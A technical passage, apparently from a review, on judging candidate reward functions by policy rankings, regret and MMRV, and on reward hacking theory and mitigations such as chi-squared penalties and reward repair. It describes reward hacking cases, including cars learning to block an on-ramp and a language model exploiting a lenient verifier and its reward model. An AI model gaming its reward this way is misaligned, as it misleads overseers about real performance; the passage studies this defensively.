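Neither results table includes a standard deviation or confidence interval. PPAC's definition averages over start states, which would give 50 rankings per score on both tasks, but the published numbers suggest far fewer distinct rankings.

With 20 untied policies, Spearman's rho can only take the values 1 − Σd²/1330, where Σd², the sum of squared rank differences, is even. The scores 0.9774, 0.7549 and 0.5203 correspond to Σd² of 30, 326 and 638. Every HalfCheetah score for the three chains except 0.9873 could come from a single ranking. An average over 50 different rankings would match such a value to four decimals only about 7% of the time. Either Wang and colleagues ranked the policies once, or nearly all start states gave the same ranking. The latter is plausible because HalfCheetah always starts in almost the same pose.

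DoorKey shows a similar pattern. With five untied policies, a score averaged over 10 rankings is always a multiple of 0.01, while a score averaged over 50 can be any multiple of 0.002. Fourteen of the 15 scores are multiples of 0.01, so each instance seems to have contributed only one distinct ranking.

The comparison between chains is therefore based on little data. In DoorKey, PPAC does better than the imitation chain on the true reward, with two swaps against six in ten chains, but this difference could be chance. HalfCheetah has one chain of each kind. Repeating the whole procedure with ten separately trained HalfCheetah experts and publishing the score for each DoorKey instance would show how much the results vary.

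### Checking the scores by training

Wang and colleagues decided how good each of the five rewards was when they designed it, and did not train agents on the rewards to check. The missing check matters most for SecondGoal-Slight on HalfCheetah, which scores 0.75 with PPAC and 0.98 with the imitation chain. The imitation chain's score predicts the result of training better if agents trained on SecondGoal-Slight run as fast as agents trained on the true reward, while PPAC's score does if they run much slower. Training ten agents on each reward and measuring their true returns would show which score is the better predictor.

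Five rewards are too few to show how well a score predicts training outcomes. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair, they computed the regret, which is how much value an optimal policy for one reward would lose under the other. They then correlated regret with each measure of distance between rewards. The correlation was 0.86 for a version of STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check for language models.

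An evaluator could test PPAC the same way. In such small environments the expert's Q-function can also be computed exactly, so the evaluator could run PPAC once with the exact function and once with the one learned from demonstrations. Comparing the two results would separate the error caused by estimating the Q-function from the error caused by PPAC itself.

Wang and colleagues describe PPAC as closer to a necessary condition for a good reward than a sufficient one, because a high score validates a reward only within the coverage of the trajectories provided. The condition is only approximately necessary, since a badly ordered chain lowers the score of even the true reward. They plan to study coverage in future work.

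As of December 2026, no replication of these tests appears to have been published, and no later paper appears to use PPAC. Two papers from 2026, *LEMUR* and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used TAC for this kind of score. The true reward was available in both, so behaviour could be ranked directly, without a generated chain.

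## Which ranking errors matter, and what ranks leave out

A candidate reward can have a high rank correlation with the reference even if it puts the worst policy first. Suppose it does this to a set of n policies and orders the rest correctly. The worst policy moves up n − 1 places and every other policy moves down one, so Σd² is (n − 1)² + (n − 1), or n(n − 1). The candidate reverses only the n − 1 pairs that contain the worst policy. This gives

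ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1)

τ = 1 − 4/n

With 20 policies, rho is 0.71 and tau is 0.80. With 100 policies, they rise to 0.94 and 0.96, even though the candidate reward function still ranks the worst policy first.

Ranking the best policy last and the others correctly gives the same scores, but this error is much less serious because the candidate's top-ranked policy is the second best. Training pushes an agent towards the top of the candidate's ranking, but neither coefficient gives the top extra weight.

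Something close to the worst-first case has happened in practice. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* ranked policies by the values that their own training algorithms had estimated from logged data. On the humanoid tasks, policies trained with the D4PG algorithm ranked best by these estimates but were the worst. D4PG trains a policy to maximise those same estimates, so it exploits errors that make them too high.

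### Measures that count the cost of an error

Ranks also leave out how far apart two policies are. Suppose five policies have these true values:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 500 | 51 | 50 | 0 |

Swapping policies C and D, which are worth 51 and 50, lowers rho to 0.9 and tau to 0.8. Instead swapping B and C, which are worth 500 and 51, gives the same rho and tau.

Researchers who select policies from logged data use a measure called regret@k. They can test only k policies in the real environment, and they want to know how much they lose by testing the k that their ranking puts first:

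regret@k = (true value of the best policy) − (true value of the best policy in the candidate's top k)

*Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides this by the gap between the truly best and worst policies, which gives a score from 0 to 1. For a reward function, k = 1 is usually the relevant choice, because training on the reward produces one policy. A larger k suits someone who will use the reward to shortlist policies.

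Other measures use only the top of the ranking. Yang and colleagues define top-k precision as the share of the truly best k policies that appear in the candidate's top k. They also define a top-k correlation, but do not make clear which k policies to correlate. The table below reports it as Spearman's rho between the candidate's ordering of its own top three policies and their true order.

Robotics researchers needed a measure that takes account of margins throughout the ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, wanted to know whether a simulator ranks robot policies as real trials do. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which has two steps:

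1. For each pair of policies, the violation is the gap between their true values if the two rankings order them differently, and zero otherwise.
2. Take the largest violation that involves each policy, and average these over all policies.

A lower MMRV is better. *AutoEval* (2025) writes the formula for any two evaluation procedures, so a candidate reward can take the simulator's place.

| Candidate's order | Rho | Tau | Regret@1 | Regret@2 | Top-3 correlation | MMRV |
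|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B D C E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A C B D E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 179.6 |
| E A B C D | 0 | 0.2 | 520 | 0 | −0.5 | 328.2 |
| B C D E A | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 399.8 |

MMRV distinguishes the harmless swap from the harmful one, while regret@1 scores them the same. Rho and tau give the same score whether a candidate puts the worst policy first or the best one last, but regret@1 tells these errors apart. Regret@2 does not penalize the candidate that puts E first, because A comes second. This is reasonable if someone will test both policies, but not if an agent will just be trained on the reward.

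MMRV gives its worst score to the candidate that ranks B first, even though B is worth 500. Moving A to the bottom places it below C and D, which are worth about 470 less than A, so each adds a large violation. Moving E to the top places it above C and D, but they are worth only about 50 more than E. MMRV measures the size of the mistakes but not whether they affect the top of the ranking, so an evaluator should report regret@1 beside it.

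The top-three correlation depends heavily on which three policies are used. If the evaluator computes it over the truly best three instead of the candidate's top three, the last two scores in that column swap, and the candidate that puts the worst policy first scores 1. The candidate's own top three are the ones to check when predicting what an agent would be trained to do.

Unlike rho and tau, MMRV is defined for a constant reward. Its formula counts a tie against the worse policy of the pair, so a constant reward scores 295.8 here. The last two candidates score worse than that, although each orders six of the ten pairs correctly.

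These disagreements also occur in real data, including the results for five robot policies in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*. When the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the simulators SIMPLER and REALM had rhos of 0.7 and 0.6. SIMPLER put the best policy first but moved the fourth-best up to second. REALM swapped the best two and moved the worst up to third. Yet REALM had the better MMRV, 0.046 against 0.102, because the policies it misordered had similar success rates. SIMPLER did better on regret@1, as it had on rho, with a score of zero, though REALM's MMRV implies that its regret is at most 11.5 percentage points.

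There were too few real trials to settle the question. Each policy was run five times on each of nine tasks, so its success rate has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points.

### What these measures need

Top-k precision and correlation require only a reference ordering. Regret@k also requires the true values of the best policy and the candidate's top k, and MMRV requires the true value of every policy. These values are available in a benchmark with a known reward, but not from a person's ranking. An evaluator who has only a ranking can still report where the candidate's top-ranked policy falls in it, which would show, for example, that the policy is last out of 20 even though rho is 0.71.

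PPAC's chain comes with surrogate values, but these are a poor substitute for true margins because they can rise while the true values fall, as in the corridor example.

Measures based on margins also depend on the scale of the true reward. In the insulin task, a candidate that ranked every patient's death above every survival could have a TAC of 0.92. Its regret@1 would be about 10¹³, which would reveal the mistake. But with a penalty that large, errors among the patients who survive would barely change MMRV.

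Regret@k depends only on the best policy in the shortlist, so it doesn't measure any harm done by testing the others. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct two estimators that rank the same policies. The first underrates some good policies, and the second overrates some bad ones. Both have a rho of 0.413 and a regret@1 of zero, but the second puts worse policies in its top three. Their alternative metric subtracts the value of the policy already in use from the best value in the shortlist, then divides by the standard deviation of the shortlist's values. It gives the first estimator the better score.

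The evaluator should choose a measure before comparing candidates. Yang and colleagues found that the best way to rank policies depended on the score used to evaluate the ranking. Choosing the ranking to suit that score worked better than sorting by average estimated value. For selection in two stages, *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends using regret to assess the final choice, and rank correlation and regret@k to assess whether the ranking can produce a useful shortlist.

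### Why a correct ranking can train slowly

Regret@k and MMRV use the size of the differences between policies under the true reward, but only the order of the policies under the candidate reward. Two candidates can therefore get perfect scores on every measure discussed so far and still differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them.

For example, a language model might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1. One candidate reward function matches these rewards exactly. Another gives 1, 0.98 and −1, so it has the same order and range. Before training, the model gives A and B with probability 49.95% each and C with probability 0.1%.

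Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this kind of training, make an answer more likely if it earns more than the model's current average. In the simplest case, where each answer y has its own adjustable score, that score changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. For answer A, this is 0.25 under the first candidate and 0.006 under the second, about 42 times less. The second candidate separates the best answer clearly only from C, which the model almost never gives.

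Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards of the answers that the current model gives to a prompt. In the example it is 0.25 for the first candidate and 0.004 for the second. Their theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

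(average initial reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as the candidate, because a model that barely changes can't improve much on either.

They then prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward that has perfect pairwise accuracy, and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate reward can have an accuracy as low as 2/n for n answers, which happens when it ranks the best answer first and reverses all the others. Its tau is then 4/n − 1, or −0.8 for 20 answers. This is the opposite case to putting the worst policy first. Tau is very low, but regret@1 is zero, and training succeeds because it moves toward the top-ranked answer.

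Razin and colleagues rank individual answers, but a policy can mix them. In the example, a model that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a true value of 0.2, which is better than always giving B. The second candidate reverses this order because it assigns 0.2 to the mixture and 0.98 to B. Including the mixture in the ranked set would have revealed the fault.

Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that if two rewards order *every* policy alike, their values satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b. Their exact gradients then differ only by the factor a, so they train identically after rescaling. The slow reward in the theorem must therefore misorder some mixtures, unless it is slow only because its scale is small.

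### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. They built one candidate by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, and trained five others on different mixtures of data. They put all the rewards on the same scale. The table shows four of the seven, with accuracy measured on the language model's own answers.

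| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

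After one pass, the Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures appear to come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to learn from. The Spearman correlation for variance was 0.71, which a random ordering of six rewards would reach about 7% of the time. The experiment shows that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

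*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that some errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer has reward 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1. If the model starts with probability 0.1% on the best answer and 10% on the mediocre one, then by the formula above the mediocre answer's score rises about 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The model settles on the mediocre answer and takes a long time to leave it. A candidate that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay, and the time saved can grow without limit as the best answer's initial probability shrinks.

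Shang and colleagues used this idea to improve pairwise accuracy. Their version does not penalize a reversed pair if the worse answer's reward is below the model's current average, since training is unlikely to make that answer more common. They trained each of four language models against 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

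### Sparse and noisy rewards

In tasks with many steps, two rewards can rank all policies the same way and still differ in how hard they are to learn from. Their exact gradients would be the same up to scale, but a real algorithm has to estimate those gradients from a limited number of runs.

If a sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). *Prompt replay* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses this to show that the learning signal peaks at a 50% success rate and vanishes near 0% and 100%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the variance is about 250 times lower than at the peak, and 100 runs have a 90% chance of containing no success at all. Potential shaping can give feedback before the agent reaches the goal, without changing the ordering of policies.

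Dense feedback that does change the ordering is less reliable. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only when both were. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained on partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. In other cases, only partial credit worked.

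*On Training in Imagination* (2026) notes that reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the gradient estimate of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, correct on average but increases its variance. The earlier switch from a steady reward of 2 to a random 10 or −6 adds this kind of noise, and it raised the standard deviation of a run's return from 5 to 9.4. If the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to the variance of the return, each training step needs about 3.6 times as many runs for the same precision.

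Variance therefore helps learning when it comes from the agent's choices and hinders learning when it comes from chance. An evaluator can roughly estimate the balance between the two from the stored rollouts by comparing the gaps between policies' average returns with the spread of returns within each policy.

### The right goal and an easy one

A test of whether a reward specifies the right goal doesn't have to measure how easily an agent learns from it. Engineers can often help an agent learn from a correct but difficult reward with shaping, more runs or a better starting policy, but training longer on a wrong reward can make the result worse. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because agents trained on accurate rewards are usually less prone to exploit errors in them. They also note that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which involves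 no training.

Ease of learning also depends on the initial policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward can be faster to learn from than another for some initial policies and slower for others of equal quality. In their experiments with public reward models, the best reward model varied between language models. A rank correlation can't predict these differences because it doesn't take the initial policy into account.

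The beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues found are a good reason to treat the two questions separately. A reward that scores the mediocre answer as low as the worst ones may get a model to the best answer sooner. But if the best answer later becomes unavailable, that reward doesn't favor the mediocre answer over a terrible one.

Still, a correct reward is of little use to an engineer whose agent never learns from it, as happened with the Lunar Lander reward given only for a safe landing. Someone auditing a learned reward, or using it to choose among existing policies, should check how the reward orders policies. When choosing a reward for a particular training run with a fixed budget, an engineer should first discard candidates that order policies badly, then try the rest in short runs with the actual algorithm and starting policy.

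## Why agreement on ranked policies may not survive optimisation

Training an agent on a candidate reward can produce behaviour unlike anything in the ranked set, and a perfect rank correlation on that set guarantees almost nothing about such behaviour. The agent may earn a high return under the candidate reward and a low one under the true reward, which is usually called reward hacking.

### A room that no ranked policy enters

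A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the policy's visit count d(s, a). Suppose an evaluator has ranked K policies, and let δ be a change to the reward that is orthogonal to each policy's visit counts, so that Σ d(s, a) · δ(s, a) = 0 for all K. Adding any multiple of δ to the reward leaves the K values unchanged, so the ranking also stays the same.

Some of these changes are harmless, but most are not when K is small. In the earlier example with nine states and five actions, fixing the whole ordering took 37 policies because there are 36 independent changes that matter. Five ranked policies can rule out at most four of those changes, and 20 policies at most 19. These limits hold even if the evaluator compares exact values, and comparing only ranks rules out less.

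For example, a robot vacuum cleaner runs for 100 minutes at a time. The true reward per minute is 2 in the kitchen, 1 in the bedroom, 0 in the hall and −5 in the study, where the robot shreds papers on the floor. The candidate reward is the same except that it is +5 in the study, because it counts shredded paper as dirt collected. The table shows how many minutes each of five ranked policies spends in each room.

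| Policy | Kitchen | Bedroom | Hall | Study | True value | Candidate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Rho and tau are both 1, and so is the Pearson correlation, which exposed the faults in the driving examples. But a robot that spends the whole run in the study has a candidate value of 500 and a true value of −500, and an agent trained on the candidate would learn to stay in the study.

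An error in a candidate reward can go undetected even when the policies used to test it visit every room. All five policies spend as long in the bedroom as in the hall, so a candidate that assigns 4 to the bedroom and −3 to the hall also gives them their exact true values. An agent trained on this candidate would stay in the bedroom all day. That policy has a candidate value of 400 but a true value of 100, which is lower than the true value of A, B or C.

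The visit counts in the table also lie on a single line, since each policy spends 20 fewer minutes in the kitchen than the one before it and 10 more in each of the bedroom and hall. The value under any reward therefore changes by the same amount from each policy to the next, so every reward's score on these five policies is 1, −1 or undefined. Checkpoints from one training run have a less extreme form of this problem.

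### Rewards that never disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, two non-trivial rewards that are not hackable must order all policies identically. Two rewards are hackable if they order some pair of policies in opposite ways, and ties don't count as disagreement. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. A non-trivial candidate therefore can't be simpler than the true reward without contradicting it on some pair of policies.

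Two rewards that never disagree about deterministic policies, except through ties, can still disagree once random policies are allowed. In one example, a cleaning robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A candidate reward gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen. Across the eight possible sets of rooms, the candidate never reverses a pair, but it ties some that the true reward separates, so tau-b is 0.76. If the robot can also act at random, one policy is to clean only the attic, with probability 0.5, which is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the candidate, so the true reward ranks it above the random policy and the candidate ranks it below.

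The proof is short if a policy can choose at random, at the start of a run, which of two other policies to follow. If two non-trivial rewards never disagree, some policy must be best under both, because otherwise the best policy for one reward and the best for the other would form a reversed pair. Likewise, some policy is worst under both. Suppose a mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its value rises steadily under both rewards, so any policy π ties with some mixture under each. Suppose π ties with λ = 0.3 under the first reward and λ = 0.5 under the second. The mixture with λ = 0.4 then beats π under the first reward and loses to it under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never disagree. Every policy must therefore have the same λ under both rewards, and both rewards order policies by λ.

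Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that don't remember the outcome of a coin toss. It also holds when only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are compared, so excluding bad or highly random policies doesn't avoid the result.

If there are no ties, a rank correlation below 1 means that the ranked set contains a reversed pair. If the correlation is 1 but the two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent, the theorem implies that a reversed pair exists outside the set. The candidate is hackable in both cases, but the theorem does not establish how bad the reversal is or whether training would reach it.

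The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has a non-trivial partner that orders the policies differently but never reverses a pair. To find one, they gradually turn the reward towards another that reverses some pair and stop when two policies first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result, which fails if all the visit counts lie on one line, as they do in the table above.

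A candidate reward function that never reverses the order of two policies in a finite set is safe for choosing among those policies. However, someone who already has a trusted ranking of them doesn't need a reward function to choose. The reward function is useful for finding new policies, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

A person may also rank a finite set of policies in an order that no reward function of the state and action can produce. Skalse and colleagues found that, in an environment with two states and two actions, such functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of the four deterministic policies. If a person's ranking is one of the other 12, no such function can have a rank correlation of 1 with it.

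*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem about simulators. If two models of an environment give different policy orderings, they will usually rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even with the correct reward. An evaluator who computes policy values in a learned model therefore risks reversals caused by the model as well as by the candidate reward function.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A reward that differs only slightly from the true reward can be hackable, and reversing the order of two policies does no harm if no algorithm would find them. Shang and colleagues give a related result for simple language-model-like policies trained with exact gradients. If a reward is wrong only about answers that the initial model almost never gives, training for a fixed time ends up close to where the true reward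 would have led. However, the probability that counts as "almost never" in their bound shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a long one.

### Correlated proxies and the blocked on-ramp

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward in a way meant to separate reasonable but imperfect rewards from useless ones. The definition depends on a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a Pearson correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

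In one traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, the two rewards are correlated because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp indefinitely, so the data showing the correlation contain hardly any examples of this behaviour.

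Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows when a loss is impossible:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the per-step reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new policy's visit frequency / reference policy's visit frequency) − 1

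The new policy can't do worse than the reference if its proxy gain is at least √((1 − r²)χ²). Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy spends 10% of its time on something the reference does 0.1% of the time, but otherwise divides its time as the reference does. Then χ² is about 9.8, and the proxy gain must reach 1.37 standard deviations before the bound rules out a loss. If the new policy does something the reference never does, the bound doesn't apply. In the house example, r would be exactly 1 under any of the five ranked policies, and nothing would limit the damage in the study.

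An evaluator can't substitute a TAC or PPAC for r in the bound, because r is a Pearson correlation over single steps. The rank correlation of whole policies can be much higher or lower, as *LEMUR* found. Calculating r also requires the true reward, so in practice someone has to guess r.

### Limiting the distance from the reference policy

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to train the policy on the proxy return minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually base it on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies' action choices at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the χ² divergence, which depends on the states the policy visits as well as the actions it takes in them.

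The difference matters in the insulin task, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The table gives the median true return over five training runs.

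| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

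Optimising any of the five proxies without a penalty led to a policy worse than the reference, although all five were correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. With the χ² penalty, every policy beat the reference, closing about 85% of the gap between the reference and the true-reward policy in the traffic and insulin tasks but only 11% in the pandemic task. A penalty on distance from the reference policy keeps the agent away from the best behaviour if that behaviour is far from anything the reference policy does.

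These figures are also optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that no one can do this when the true reward is unknown. They treat the true reward as any function that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. Their bound is

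true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With r = 0.9, χ² = 9.8 and a proxy gain of 2, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.75 standard deviations, while the earlier bound guarantees 0.71. Rearranging the two formulas shows that they rule out a loss under exactly the same condition, so the new bound guarantees larger gains but doesn't rule out a loss for any more policies.

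Across five tasks, the policies from Liu and colleagues did better in the worst case than those trained with the χ² penalty, and had comparable true returns. A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the weights of the worst-case reward show which fault would do the most harm. But the advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that was missing from training, and a missing feature is a common reason for a proxy to be wrong.

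Liu and colleagues still have to choose r, and their search selected values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues, in the original method, had undertrained the neural network that estimates how unusual each visit is. The resulting agents still entered states that the reference policy never visits. Training the network more reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no such visits by any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

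An evaluator with a ranked set of policies could use a mixture of them as the reference policy, so that the agent stays near behaviour that someone has already judged. A more varied set would then also give the agent more room to improve.

### How well test scores predict the result for language models

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples predicts the results of optimising a language model against it. They trained ten reward models on one dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, and optimised a language model against each reward model. Spearman's rho between accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.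 Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

The gap between the two methods fits the argument about distance. Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the result stays within what the model already produces. PPO has no such limit, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a distance penalty.

They also varied the test pairs. Taking the responses from the language model they later optimised brought no consistent benefit. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-n sampling, comparisons of middling responses with poor ones predicted the outcome best, while for PPO, comparisons of top responses with middling ones did. An evaluator who plans to optimise an agent heavily should therefore include policies about as good as the trained agent is likely to become, because ranking only weak policies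 tests the wrong part of the ordering.

The ten reward models differed mainly in how many random labelling errors their training data contained. Random errors are less likely than systematic ones to leave a single loophole for a policy to exploit, so the correlations may be higher than they would be for reward models with different designs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. For PPO, they call the benchmark a helpful signal, but the best reward model depended on the training setup. Performance after training can drop significantly if the reward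 model isn't built from the same line of models as the language model. They therefore advise against simply taking the highest-scoring reward model.

Newer studies have found even weaker correlations. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and performance after training was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On one of them, HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 for a score that also counted whether the reasons were sound. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation, so the result is weak evidence about whether accuracy can separate good reward models from bad ones. It does suggest that a reward model can choose correctly for reasons that fail on new answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on the preferences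 of individual users, reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO significantly better than other benchmarks do.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which optimisation widened the gap between a checker's verdicts and actual correctness. A language model was trained on the verdicts of an imperfect automatic checker for 20 rounds with 16 responses each. The share of test responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repetitions. Anyone who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress. The checker was already far too lenient at the start, however, so this isn't a case of near-perfect agreement breaking down.

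Developers of full-scale models have the same problem. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), performance under the first training recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Performance levelled off early under the second recipe and improved throughout under the final one, which penalised length because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The developers noticed the collapse because they kept scoring the model separately on held-out comparisons.

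### Adding the right policies

The simplest way to improve a ranked set is to add policies that behave in ways the existing ones do not. Suppose the evaluator of the vacuum cleaner adds a policy that spends 70 minutes in the kitchen and 10 in each of the other rooms. Its true value is 100, between C and D, but its candidate value is 200, above A. Tau falls from 1 to 0.6, which makes the fault in the candidate reward function obvious.

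It is hard to know which policy to add, because someone who had thought of the study would probably have written the reward correctly. Training policies on several objectives helps, as does mixing expert and random behaviour, which exposed the Mirage reward in the maze. But each added policy can rule out at most one more independent kind of error.

It is more efficient to search for policies on which the rewards disagree. If two candidates both score 1, an evaluator can train a single policy to maximise the difference between their returns, then ask a person to judge what it does. In the house example, suppose the second faulty candidate, which gives the wrong reward in the bedroom, gives the correct −5 in the study. The policy that maximises the first candidate's return minus the second's goes straight to the study, and a person who sees this can tell which candidate is right about that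 room. This method can't reveal an error that both candidates share.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, find a candidate reward function's errors by training a policy on it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy.
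3. Ask someone which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction, add it to the original reward, and start again.

If the reward is too high for something the agent can do, the trained policy will probably learn to do it, and comparison with the reference policy shows that it is bad. PBRR is designed to leave the reward unchanged for pairs of trajectories that the original reward already orders correctly. When the order is wrong, PBRR favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because reward hacking typically comes from a reward that is too high somewhere.

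Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with preferences simulated from the true reward. After two corrections, it outperformed every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. It still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was random, so the reference doesn't have to be good. They also proved that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences and policies that are exactly optimal for the current reward, neither of which is realistic.

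Comparing rankings is attractive mainly because it avoids training a policy on each candidate reward, whereas PBRR trains one in every round. That is reasonable for a reward that someone will train on anyway, but not for screening hundreds of candidates. A sensible compromise is to screen by rank correlation first and repair only the best few.

Even a repaired reward has been tested only up to a certain amount of optimisation. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results, but in the insulin task it eventually made performance worse.

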